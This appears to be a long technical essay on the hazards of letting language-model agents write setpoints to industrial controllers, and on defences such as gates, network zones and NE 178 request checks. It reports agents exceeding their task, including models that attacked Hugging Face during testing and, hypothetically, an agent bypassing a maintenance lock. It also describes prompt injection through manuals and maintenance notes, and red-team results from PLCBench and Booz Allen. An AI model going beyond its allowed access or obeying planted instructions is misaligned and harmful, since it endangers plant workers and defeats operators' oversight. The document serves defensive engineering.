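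The setpoint of 90 is the harder error to catch. It is 20 degrees above the value the operator wanted and 5 degrees above the temperature at which the ingredient decomposes, but it is still within the normal range. That range covers every step of the recipe, and 90 is dangerous in only one of them. To notice the error, someone has to know both the request and the previous setpoint.

At 100 °C the alarm does sound, but only 15 minutes after the write. If the operator added the ingredient straight away, it has by then been above 85 °C for ten minutes. The trip may not help much either, because a decomposing ingredient can produce its own heat, and the temperature may keep climbing after the trip shuts the heater down. A trip designed for a heater fault does not necessarily protect against every consequence of a wrong setpoint.

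Repeating a relative instruction does not correct the error. If an operator sees 90 and repeats "lower by 10", the value becomes 80 if the agent obeys correctly this time, and 100 if it makes the same mistake again. The safe correction is to state the intended value, as in "set it to 70".

### When the number is right and the plant is not

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a command can be unsafe because of the system's state, even when every component in the control loop operates properly. For example, a setpoint of 70 °C may be a correct value and still do harm if the system is in the wrong state for it.

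In the simplest case, the agent writes to the wrong machine. If vessels 3 and 5 both run at temperatures between 70 and 90, a setpoint of 70 meant for vessel 3 looks normal when written to vessel 5, and the read-back from vessel 5 returns 70. This one mistake causes two deviations, because vessel 5 cools when it should not and vessel 3 stays at its old setpoint.

Unit errors are sometimes obvious. If the controller expects degrees Celsius and the agent sends 158, the Fahrenheit equivalent of 70°C, the vessel heats until it trips. Errors are harder to notice, and so more dangerous, when the two units give similar numbers. Fifty kilograms of a solvent that weighs 0.8 kg per litre is 62.5 litres. If the controller expects kilograms and the agent sends 62.5, the vessel gets a quarter more solvent than intended, and many plants would accept either amount.

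An agent may also act on an old reading. The model's input contains the results of earlier tool calls, so a temperature from twenty minutes ago can look just like a current one. Reading the sensor again helps, unless it is stuck at one value or a technician has disconnected it for calibration.

When two people or programs change the same setpoint, one can undo the other's change even if it has just read the current value. Suppose somebody asks the agent to lower a temperature setpoint by 5 degrees, and the tool reads 80. The operator then sees foam in the vessel and sets 72 at the panel. The tool subtracts 5 from 80 and writes 75, which overrides the operator and raises the setpoint by 3 degrees. The gap between reading and writing is short if a single function does both, but it can last several seconds or longer if the model reads in one call and writes in another.

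A value that is safe in normal operation can be dangerous during start-up or maintenance. A setpoint of 80 °C is harmless for a full vessel, but in an empty one the sensor hangs in air, so its reading may hardly rise while the heater runs at full power. Interlocks that the designers relied on may also be bypassed for a test. On a packaging line, raising the conveyor speed from 10 to 20 metres per minute is routine with the guard closed, but it could crush the hand of a technician clearing a jam inside the guard. A safety function should limit the speed while the guard is open, but it may be missing or bypassed, and the speed variable does not show whether anyone is inside.

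Chemical plants often have no barrier keeping people away from hazardous equipment. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) lists the presence of nonessential workers during start-up among the safety issues. An agent that changes a value during start-up would need information about who is nearby, which the plant may not record.

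Changes that are acceptable individually can also be unacceptable in combination. Suppose a reaction gives off 80 kW of heat and the cooling system can remove 100 kW. Raising the feed rate by 15% increases the heat to 92 kW, which the cooling can handle. Reducing the cooling water lowers its capacity to 90 kW, which is enough for the original 80 kW. With both changes, the reaction gives off 2 kW more than the cooling can remove. The vessel warms slowly at first, but reactions generally speed up as they warm, so the surplus grows. Two people on different shifts could each have had good reason to request one of these changes.

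Limits can also move in small steps. If the alarm at 95 °C keeps sounding for no good reason, raising it by 2 °C seems modest. After seven such steps, the alarm is at 109 °C, one degree below the trip, and the operator has almost no time to respond. A check has to compare each new limit with the one the designers chose, because comparing it only with the previous limit would never show a large change.

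### Why limits and bypasses are worse targets than setpoints

A wrong setpoint starts one disturbance, which the alarm and the trip can still stop, but a wrong alarm limit or a bypassed interlock weakens the plant's protection against later disturbances until someone corrects it.

Suppose the vessel heads towards a dangerous temperature once every two years, operators who hear the alarm stop the rise nine times in ten, and the trip has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. These figures are invented but plausible. They give an expected accident frequency of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year, or one accident in 2,000 years.

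| Wrong write | Calculation | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| One setpoint above the trip limit | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Alarm limit out of reach for a year | 0.5 × 0.01 | 1 in 200 |
| Trip in bypass for a year | 0.5 × 0.1 | 1 in 20 |

On these figures, a bypass that nobody notices for a year is fifty times as dangerous as a wildly wrong setpoint. The comparison depends on how long each error lasts and how often it happens. A bypass lasting one week would carry about the same risk as the wrong setpoint, and five such setpoint errors in a year would match the lost alarm. However, a setpoint error is usually noticeable, while a bypass can stay in place for a year. The calculation also assumes that the alarm and the trip fail independently.

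People also have a constant incentive to request these changes, because raising an alarm limit stops the noise and bypassing an interlock gets the line running, so both appear to work. Authority to make such a change is little evidence that the change is wise. After a 2004 explosion at a Sterigenics plant in California that sterilises medical products, CSB faulted the company for not ensuring that a maintenance supervisor with authority to override safety systems had the necessary understanding. An agent with write access to a bypass has the same authority, but nobody can assume it has that understanding.

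### Bayer CropScience, Taum Sauk and Oldsmar

Language models did not cause the accidents at Bayer CropScience in 2008 or Taum Sauk in 2005, and none of the accounts of the Oldsmar event in 2021 mentions one. These sources report no plant accident caused by a language model. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a plant could record such an accident only as a wrong setpoint, or not publish it.

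CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the explosion of a vessel called the residue treater at Bayer's insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The vessel destroyed leftover methomyl, a toxic insecticide, by heating it in solvent to about 135 °C. Methomyl fed into hot solvent broke down roughly as fast as it arrived, but in a cold vessel it would accumulate and could later react all at once. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

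According to several operators, the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some of them were used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve 5 to 10 degrees early, because the reaction supplied the remaining heat. This had worked before, and they did it again during the start-up in August 2008, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with hot solvent. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed, and the waste contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the design amount.

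By early evening the vessel was at 60 to 65 °C, and soon afterwards the temperature began to climb steadily. The operator believed the heater was working. An instrument showed steam flowing to it, but investigators later found the steam valve closed. The heat was coming from the reaction. An agent reading the same data would have seen no sign of a fault.

The pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, sent two colleagues to look, and switched the vessel to full cooling. The vessel exploded at 10:33, and both colleagues died, one of them 41 days later.

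Bayer protected the interlocks with a password, but during start-up a supervisor's logon stayed open, so anyone at the screen could defeat them. The company had also carried out a HAZOP in 2005. The team covered 37 sections of the plant in 12 days of about six hours, or just under two hours per section, which CSB considers too little time for such a complex unit. The team assumed that the interlocks would be active in every mode of operation. It also noted that operators could alter alarm settings without authorisation, but made no recommendation about access.

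CSB found that the bypasses led directly to the runaway reaction, but it also blamed skipped start-up steps, poor training on the new control system, and missing and broken valves. An agent with access through that open logon could have removed the interlocks, but confining it to a few setpoints would have prevented this.

Taum Sauk, in Missouri, was a mountaintop reservoir that pumps filled so the water could later generate electricity. Two probes near the rim were supposed to stop the pumps if water reached them. According to a Highway Patrol report described in St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), employees of the owner, Ameren, raised the probes so they could fill the reservoir higher. Ameren did not comment.

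At the Upper Taum Sauk reservoir, two probes were meant to stop the pumps before the water overflowed. The lower probe's design elevation was 1,596.0 feet, but it was reportedly at 1,596.7 in December 2004 and was at 1,597.4 when the reservoir failed a year later. Somebody had also changed the controller's program so that the pumps stopped only after both probes had stayed wet for 60 seconds, although the designers had meant each probe to work independently. The plant ran with this logic for about a year. The *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History*, from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), states that the remaining pump did not shut down until water had been overflowing for six to seven minutes. The embankment collapsed, and the flood injured five people. ASDSO also points to flaws in design and construction, so the probes were not the only cause.

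Oldsmar is a better-known but weaker case. In February 2021, officials in this Florida city announced that an intruder had used remote-access software to change a setting at the water plant. According to Good Morning America, the change took sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million for a few minutes. An operator noticed and reversed it. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) quotes the city manager, Al Braithwaite, as saying that acidity alarms would otherwise have alerted staff in time.

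Two years later, Braithwaite called it a "non-event" and attributed it to an overzealous employee, CyberScoop reported. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. That statement does not confirm Braithwaite's version, and Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) also quotes one agency's spokesperson as saying the investigation was still open. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence of an attack, but it remains a fair example for a hazard study of a "more" deviation, by a factor of 111, and of a setpoint error that an operator could see and reverse within minutes.

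## Attackers, injected instructions and agents that exceed their task

An outsider who wants to change a controller's values normally has to get into the plant network, find the controller and work out which variable does what. A plant that gives an agent write access has already done this work for it. Anyone who can influence the agent may be able to use its access without attacking the controller.

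### The agent as a way into the plant

Stored login data is the most obvious weakness. Hofmann and colleagues' system prompt holds both the logins and the variable addresses. An attacker who found a prompt like this in a log file could write to the controllers directly from a computer on the same network, without the agent.

An attacker can also mislead the model without touching the login data. A language model receives its standing instructions, the operator's request and the results of its tool calls as one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only information. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody puts an instruction into a document that the agent reads, and the model may carry it out. In a plant, the instruction could be in an alarm log, a supplier's manual, a maintenance note or a tag description, the short text that engineers attach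 to a variable. Far more people can edit these texts than can write to a controller. For example, a contractor who has no access to setpoints could change them indirectly by writing an instruction in a maintenance report that an agent reads and obeys.

An agent can follow an instruction that doesn't apply to its task even without an attacker, because manuals consist largely of instructions. "Set the pressure to 6 bar before starting" is good advice for someone starting the machine. An agent that opened the manual to look up a fault code should ignore that instruction, and usually will, but nothing in the software guarantees it.

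Checking access rights doesn't reveal an injected instruction, because the agent sends the resulting write from its own valid account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

The server that runs the tools is another target. If the model sends a command to write 72, an attacker who controls the server could make it write 92 and then return 72 when the model reads the value back. Neither the model nor an operator who relies on the model's reply would detect the change, though a panel that reads the controller directly would show 92. If every department shares one tool server, as Hofmann and colleagues prefer, the attacker gains access to every machine at once.

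Finally, the connection may stay open when nobody needs it. An agent that makes ten one-minute writes a week needs a write connection for ten of the week's 10,080 minutes. If the connection is permanent, an intruder could also use it during the other 10,070.

### 240 attacks on real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent that can reach a controller can also do sustained harm to the process it controls. The tests used four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each ran a real control program, while a computer simulated the process and supplied the sensor values. The processes were a single tank, a heater, a vessel in which both level and temperature mattered, and a set of four connected tanks.

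Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings. It did not receive the communication protocol, the list of variables or the control program. It was limited to 100 actions and one hour. To succeed on the heater, for example, it had to keep the temperature above 130 °C for 30 consecutive seconds. Each of five models attempted all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for 240 runs in total.

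The researchers first checked that each process stayed out of the harmful state for an hour if nobody interfered, and that a script written with full knowledge of the variables could reach the goal. Conventional software then scored every run from recorded network traffic and process values, without using the agent's account of its progress.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
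| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Made a write that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a variable that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The 98 runs that ended before a valid read shouldn't reassure a plant that operates its own agent. Nearly all of them were on two of the controllers, where most agents either couldn't find the service or couldn't get a working connection to it. A plant's own agent starts with a working connection and a list of named variables, so an attacker who takes it over needs to find neither. In 141 of the 142 runs where the agent could read, it could also write. A plant that wants its agent only to read must therefore block the agent's writes at the controller or the server.

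In 62 runs, the agent wrote to a variable that the process uses but did not sustain the final goal. A value that the controller accepts can still fail to have a lasting effect, because the program may overwrite it on its next pass or another control loop may compensate. The heater had a trip that forced cooling when the temperature exceeded 135 °C, so the agent had to hold the temperature within a band of 5 degrees. In the four-tank process, the agent had to raise one tank above 85% while keeping another between 45 and 60%, and only 11 of the 33 runs that wrote to the process achieved this.

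An accepted write and a physical effect are therefore different events, and a plant should monitor both. Writes give the earlier warning. Among the runs that reached each stage, the median was 18 actions to the first write to a process variable and 42 to the full harmful state. But a log of writes can't show which ones matter. Process measurements show which writes had a physical effect, but they do so later and miss a raised alarm limit, which would not have counted as a success in these tests.

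The process's resistance is not a reliable safeguard, because it mostly stopped the less successful models and a plant can't choose which model an attacker uses. GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it wrote to a process variable. The other four models (Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7) did so in 37 of 97. Even GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts in only 9 of the 16 combinations. The researchers also counted an explicit refusal as a failed run, so a low overall score may partly reflect refusals.

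Readings that help a plant's agent choose a sensible setpoint would also help an attacker who had taken over the agent. In a further comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave agents additional values from inside the process and its control loops. Among runs in which the agent wrote to a process variable, 64.0% reached the goal with these values and 44.2% without them.

The simulations used simplified processes, and the researchers describe no operator who could have stepped in. A large vessel may take hours to reach a dangerous temperature, which gives people more time to intervene. The results are evidence of what agents can do to a controller and its control loop, but they don't give the probability of an accident at any particular plant.

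### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

PLCBench starts after the attacker has reached the controller. The US consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton also tested the earlier steps, in an isolated laboratory in Virginia built to resemble a factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones. The models received the boundaries of the network sections but no engineering documents. They met all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model went from a breach at the edge of the network to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model gained administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it.

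A gateway in the supervisory system held live, authenticated connections to fourteen devices across both production areas, including every controller the model had identified, so access to the gateway gave access to all fourteen. The model also reported that it could command the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model inferred this possibility, and that the test did not show false measurements deceiving a real operator. Still, operators have to see a wrong setpoint before they can correct it, so a plant that expects them to catch an agent's errors should give them a reading that doesn't come through the same gateway.

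Some defences worked, at least for a while. Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting blocked a remote motor start. In other cases the models changed their method or found another route. A local-control setting at the motor can be more effective than a firewall because it blocks every remote route instead of one among several, but one blocked start is little evidence of how often it would work.

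The tests have serious limits. Booz Allen did not name the models, though the Greek technology outlet Infocom reports that there were two. People approved every use of a vulnerability and every action with a physical effect, so the tests do not show what the models would have done unsupervised. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and Eurasia Review notes that independent replication would be needed to establish how widely the results apply. The company itself calls the results preliminary. The "eight out of eight" figure counts objectives, not attempts, so it can't be compared with a success rate such as PLCBench's 31%.

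### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

Attackers already use AI against industrial controllers outside the laboratory, though in a more limited way. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies published a joint advisory, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in Siemens S7 controllers, and who disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet. The targeted models include the standard and safety versions of the S7-1500, the type of controller in Hofmann and colleagues' demonstrator.

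The agencies assess that the attackers are probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory reports read and write operations on controller memory, but no physical damage. It also describes people using AI to write scripts, rather than an agent choosing each step itself. In May, Dragos, an industrial security company, reported a case closer to an autonomous agent. According to Help Net Security, an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached those systems.

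The advisory also creates a practical problem for plants that use agents. Its warning signs include connections from computers other than engineering workstations, Python scripts that communicate with controllers, writes outside planned change times and configuration changes without a work order. A plant's own agent could produce all of these during normal operation. Hofmann and colleagues' tools, for example, are Python functions, although they use OPC UA rather than the Siemens protocol that the advisory covers. If the security team turns off the warnings for the agent's computer, an intruder on that computer becomes hard to detect. Recording a request number with every write would be safer, because monitoring software could then raise an alarm about any write without one.

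Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that denying attackers a path to the critical system matters more than better detection of AI. A plant that gives an agent permanent write access has deliberately built such a path.

### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also go beyond its instructions when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI had asked the models to solve a hacking challenge during testing, and they attacked the company in the course of that task. The attack involved no plant equipment, and no AI laboratory appears to have disclosed a case that did.

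The case is still relevant to a plant because it concerns how an agent responds to an obstacle. Suppose an agent is assigned to keep a dryer at 140 °C, and the controller rejects its write because a technician has locked the variable for maintenance. The agent should stop and report this. But if the agent's computer also has the engineering software installed or an operator's session open, the agent may be able to change the value there. Booz Allen's models looked for other routes because that was their task, but an agent that did the same in production would bypass the technician's lock.

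A plant can't rely on the agent's instructions to prevent prompt injection or to keep the agent within its task. The controller receives the same write whether the model made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or exceeded its task, so limits outside the model apply in all three cases.

### Zones, conduits and outgoing data

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant's network into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is the set of connections between zones. The plant decides what traffic each conduit needs and blocks all other traffic.

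For an agent that adjusts two heated vessels, the tool server could have its own zone between the business network and the plant. One conduit would carry writes from it to a few named variables in the vessels' controllers, and none would lead to the packaging line or the safety system. An attacker who took over the tool server could still set a bad temperature in either vessel, but could not reach the safety system's trip. This works only if no device creates an unplanned connection between the zones. The gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory had live connections into both production areas, so anyone who controlled it could cross between them.

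The series also defines security levels, which are unrelated to the safety integrity levels. Level 2 is meant to withstand deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills, and level 3 is meant to withstand attackers with skills specific to industrial control. PLCBench and Booz Allen's tests suggest that a capable model can supply some of those specific skills. A plant that chose level 2 because it expected only attackers without industrial control skills should reconsider that choice.

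Many uses of a language model need only data from the plant, which the plant can send out without accepting any in return. NSA recommends one-way gateways, where appropriate, for connections to historians, the databases that record plant measurements. The plant copies its measurements to an outside database, and the agent works on the copy. The agent can't write to a controller through the gateway, even if it follows injected instructions. A person who agrees with its advice enters the new value at the panel.

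If operators want automatic changes, software inside the plant can fetch proposed values from a server outside. Every connection is then opened from inside the plant, so the agent needs no permanent access to the plant's network. This removes one way in for intruders, but a proposed value can still be wrong, so the plant still has to check each one before it reaches the controller.

### An identity and narrow rights for the agent

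An agent should have its own account. If it uses an operator's login, the records won't show which of them made a given write, and the security team can't disable the agent's access without also locking out the operator.

An agent's account should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that adjusts the temperature of one vessel needs write access to one setpoint. It may need to read the alarm limit, but not to change it. Which variables the agent can change matters more than how many, since write access to one bypass can be more dangerous than write access to ten ordinary setpoints. The plant can grant write access that expires when the task ends.

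An agent can log in without the model seeing the password. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* describes how Walid Dimachkie of Appgate would route outside contractors' sessions through an intermediary that inserts the login data without revealing it, records the session and can end it immediately. The same arrangement would suit an agent and correct the weakness in Hofmann and colleagues' prompt. Justin Chin of Ping Identity suggests running such gateways in a monitoring-only mode at first and tightening the rules gradually. Both men work for companies that sell such gateways, but their advice doesn't depend on a particular product.

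Ending a session immediately can leave mismatched settings if the agent has written only one of two values that belong together, such as a temperature and its holding time. The plant therefore needs a rule for this case, such as restoring both old values. Dimachkie similarly notes that automatic countermeasures could interrupt a process as important as a military base's water supply.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, NSA's October 2026 guidance for military and national security systems applies a principle called zero trust, in which the operator assumes that attackers may already be inside the network and continuously verifies users, devices and communications. This helps against stolen login data and intruders moving from one machine to the next. It helps much less against prompt injection, because an agent that has obeyed a planted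 instruction is still using an authorized account, computer and connection. The protection from dual approval, which IEC 62443 provides for some actions, also depends on what the two approvers know about the proposed value.

A plant can also keep untrusted text away from write access. One agent might read manuals and maintenance reports and answer questions about them, while a second has the write tool and receives only the operator's request and the current process values. Any free text passed from the first agent to the second can carry a planted instruction. Restricting what passes to a number and a variable from a fixed list prevents this, though the number may still be wrong.

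### Local and remote switches

Many motors and machines have a switch that selects local or remote control. In the local position, a properly wired machine responds to the buttons beside it and ignores start commands from the network. A technician can turn the switch without knowing anything about the agent, and the agent can't turn it back unless software can also change the setting.

The switch protects only while it is in the local position. An agent needs remote control to change setpoints during normal production, so the switch offers little protection against a wrong setpoint then. It is most useful during maintenance, cleaning and start-up, when people are near the equipment. It is not a substitute for disconnecting the power before someone reaches into a machine.

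Engineers should test what the switch's local position blocks. On some machines, it may stop remote start commands while the controller still accepts new parameter values. An agent could then write a higher speed during the repair, and the change would have no effect until somebody switched the machine back to remote and started it. Displaying the stored speed beside the switch, or restoring a known set of values before the restart, would deal with this. Some safety controllers have a key switch for a similar purpose, which mattered in the Triton attack.

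Engineers need backups to restore known values. Infocom reports that Booz Allen recommends keeping tested backups of controller programs, settings and operator screens, and practicing how to return a plant to a trustworthy state. If the plant uses an agent, the backups should also be stored where the agent can't reach them. Otherwise an attacker who uses the agent to change a trip limit might also be able to change the copy that engineers would compare it with.

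## Automatic checks between the agent and the controller

A gate is conventional software that uses fixed rules to accept or refuse each write an agent requests. It applies the same rules regardless of why a value is wrong.

### The gate, step by step

In the design below, the agent has no login for the controller and can only send requests to the gate. Each request contains the variable, the new value with its unit, the old value that the tool read, and a request number. The gate refuses a request as soon as the request fails a check.

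1. **Known variable.** The gate looks the variable up in a fixed list. If an interlock bypass is not on the list, the agent can't change it.
2. **Permitted writer.** The list names the accounts that may change each variable.
3. **Type and unit.** The value must have the data type and the unit that the controller stores. A temperature in Fahrenheit fails, and so does one without a unit.
4. **Range.** The value must lie between a lowest and a highest limit.
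5. **Step size.** The gate reads the current value from the controller and refuses a change that is too large. It also refuses if the current value differs from the old value in the request, because somebody has changed it in the meantime.
6. **Rate over time.** The gate adds up the changes of the last hour, so that many small steps can't make a large one.
7. **Plant state.** The vessel must be full, for example, with no maintenance lock on it.
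8. **Conflict.** The gate compares the request with other pending changes. It might refuse a higher feed rate while a reduction in cooling water is under way.
9. **Request number.** The gate accepts each number once.
10. **Write.** The gate sends the value to the controller.
11. **Read-back.** The gate reads the variable again, directly from the controller.
12. **Watch.** For a set time, the gate compares the process measurements with what the change should cause.
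13. **Restore.** If the read-back or the watch fails, the gate writes the old value back and alerts the operator.

Checks 5 to 8 use live values, which go out of date, so the gate should run them immediately before the write and hold other requests for the same variable until the write has finished.

The operator's screen should issue one request number for each request the operator makes. If the tool instead creates a new number for every call, a model that calls the tool twice for the same request gets two valid numbers, and both writes pass. Issuing the numbers from the screen also blocks a planted instruction, unless it can use the number of a genuine request. An agent that reacts to plant events has no operator request, so the software that reports the events would have to issue its numbers.

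Restoring the old value isn't always safe. The gate should restore it only if the variable still holds the value the gate wrote. Otherwise, it could undo a change the operator has since made at the panel. For some variables, the old value may also have become more dangerous than the new one, for instance because an ingredient has been added. An engineer has to decide for each variable whether the gate restores the old value or only calls the operator.

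### Lowering the vessel's setpoint by 10

In the heated vessel example, the setpoint is 80 °C and the next ingredient decomposes from 85 °C. The gate permits setpoints from 70 to 90 °C and changes of up to 10 °C at a time. The operator asks the agent to lower the temperature by 10 °C. The table shows what each check would do on its own.

| Values the tool sends | Range and step size | Request number | Direction |
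|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 90 (missing minus sign) | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| 90, then 100 | Refuse 100 | Refuse the repeat | Refuse both |
| 70, then 60 | Refuse 60 | Refuse the repeat | Pass both |

The wrong-sign write to 90 passes because 90 is just inside the range and exactly one permitted step from 80. A smaller step limit would not help, because it would also block the correct value, 70, which is equally far from 80. The later checks also miss the error, since the read-back returns 90 and the temperature rises towards its setpoint as it should. At 1 °C per minute, the vessel passes 85 °C after five minutes.

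The range check catches the repeated writes only because the setpoint started in the middle of a narrow range. If the operator had asked for 5 degrees less and the tool had run twice, the setpoint would have gone to 75 and then 70. Both are within the limits, so only the request number would have stopped the second write.

A direction check catches a change with the wrong sign. The request includes a field for the intended direction, and if that field is "down", the gate refuses any new value above the current one. The field must come from a source other than the model's tool call, because the mistake that dropped the minus sign could also set the field to "up". The operator could set it by pressing an arrow on the screen, or a simple program could search the operator's typed text for words such as "lower" and "reduce" and ask the operator for the direction if it finds none.

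In Hofmann and colleagues' test with 250 commands, such a check could have stopped all nine sign errors. It would have missed other errors, such as when GPT-5 nano set a motor speed to 5 instead of lowering it by 5, because the speed presumably still went down. The command "Adjust motorspeed to 30" contains no direction, so the gate would have to compare the number the tool sends with the number in the operator's text. Asking the operator to confirm the final value would also work.

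### Checks that belong in the controller

A gate between the agent and the controller checks only the writes that pass through it. Operator panels, the engineering tool and other OPC UA clients write to the controller directly, and so could an agent that found an operator's session open. Any check that should apply to all writes therefore belongs in the controller's own program.

The controller's program can check setpoints by keeping two variables for each one. Outside software may write only to the "requested setpoint". On every pass, the program tests the requested value and, if it is acceptable, copies it to the "active setpoint", which is the only one the control loop uses. A third variable, "apply", lets the program adopt a new temperature and holding time in the same pass, so that a vessel never runs with one new value and one old one.

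The controller can check the range, the step size, the plant state and conflicts between related variables, because it already holds the values it needs. It can also move the active setpoint gradually. At 0.2 °C per minute, a wrong setpoint of 90 °C would take 25 minutes to bring the vessel from 80 to 85 °C, which gives the operator 20 minutes more than before. Checks on the permitted writer, the request number and the direction fit better in the gate, because they concern the request rather than the plant. The gate also has to check units, because the controller receives 158 without a unit.

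The limits should be constants in the program or variables that outside software can't change. Otherwise an attacker could raise a limit and then the setpoint. Hofmann and colleagues' coating machine already stores a minimum and a maximum for each parameter, so its controller would need only two comparisons per parameter to enforce them.

The gate and these controller checks belong to the basic control system, so they earn little credit in a safety calculation.

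### NAMUR's Verification of Request

Before language models, plants already needed a safe way to accept better setpoints calculated by optimisation software outside the control system. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, covers this in its recommendation NE 178, "Verification of Request", which NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* lists with the date 10 March 2025. Data leaves the plant through a one-way connection, and requests enter only through a fixed series of checks.

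NE 178 sets out the steps but does not specify how to implement them. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) implemented all six steps on one industrial computer and tested them on a laboratory stirring module. One valid request set the stirring motor to 700 revolutions per minute. Seven other tests each triggered a refusal or an error message.

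| Step | What the software does | What made the test fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Checks who is asking and what they may change | An unknown user; an operator without rights to the motor speed |
| Request verification | Checks that the request is complete | A missing description |
| Mapping | Finds the controller variables concerned | A kind of change that nobody had defined |
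| Propagation | Holds the request in a queue, ordered by priority | An empty queue |
| Acceptance | Checks that the equipment is ready | A required person was not present |
| Mapping verification | Works out the final values and checks them | A value outside its range |

The mapping step would suit an agent well because the model's prompt would need no controller addresses. The requester asks for a "motor speed configuration" in a named module, and software inside the plant finds the variable. One request can also stand for several linked changes. If somebody asks for more of material A, the rules can raise the other feeds in proportion to keep the recipe intact, and the system makes all of the changes or none. The system calculates relative changes such as "30%" in the last step, from the plant's values at that moment, so an old reading in the request does no harm.

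The acceptance step can apply rules that a range check cannot express. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) give the example of an outside program that asks to close a water tank's supply valve permanently. "Closed" is always a permitted position for the valve, but their software refuses the request if the water level is below the midpoint between its lowest and highest thresholds. They add that the aim in the draft of NE 178 was for plants to automate acceptance and avoid human involvement. That aim suits a speed adjustment better than a bypass.

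A plant would need to address two issues before putting an agent behind such a system. Zhao and colleagues trust an optimisation program installed on the plant's own device and exempt it from authentication, so an agent installed there would also skip authentication. The six steps end with the write, so the plant would need other software to monitor the process and restore old values. Eight test cases entered by hand show that each check works once, but they don't show how the system would handle thousands of requests from a language model. Zhao and colleagues write that industry has not yet fully implemented the NE 178 mechanism, although ABB and Emerson offer proprietary versions.

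### Checking a proposal against the piping diagram

A list of variables and ranges doesn't show how the equipment is connected. That information is in the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor in a plant. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses a computer-readable version of this diagram to check what a model proposes.

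In Schall's framework, the model only observes and proposes. It receives process values, measurements over time, the diagram and the operating procedures, and it suggests an action. Conventional software with fixed rules then decides whether to carry the action out. It checks four things in the diagram:

- whether the named device exists
- whether anything can move it (a valve can open, a temperature sensor can't)
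- whether the proposal agrees with the position the device takes when its power or air supply fails
- what lies downstream, by following the pipes from the device

The software also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

Schall tested the framework on five simulated scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, and the others were a polymer reactor and a dryer. Across 50 runs, the model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of them, depending on the scenario. The fixed checks caught every invalid proposal "in the covered categories" and every covered fault in 43 proposals that Schall had written to contain faults.

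A proposal falls in the "covered categories" if it breaks one of the structural rules or is on the list of forbidden actions. The perfect score therefore means that the software applied its own rules without error, which matters because a bug in the gate would affect every write. It does not measure the share of all dangerous proposals that the checks would stop. For example, the wrong-sign write to 90 °C names a real control loop that software can adjust, so it would probably pass all four structural checks, and the list would catch it only if somebody had thought to forbid that temperature at that stage of the recipe. The score also leaves out correct proposals that the checks refuse by mistake, so a gate that refused everything would still score 100%.

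The other figure, 10 to 70%, is a better guide for a plant. It suggests that engineers should expect a gate to refuse proposals often, and that how an agent behaves after a refusal matters.

### Selectors that settle conflicts

Two reasonable requests can conflict. Control engineers have long handled this with selectors, small functions that pass on the lowest or highest of several values. Suppose a steam valve heats a vessel, and the temperature loop's output is 60% open while the pressure loop limits the valve to 40%. A minimum selector sends 40% to the valve, and would still send 40% if the temperature loop's output rose to 100%.

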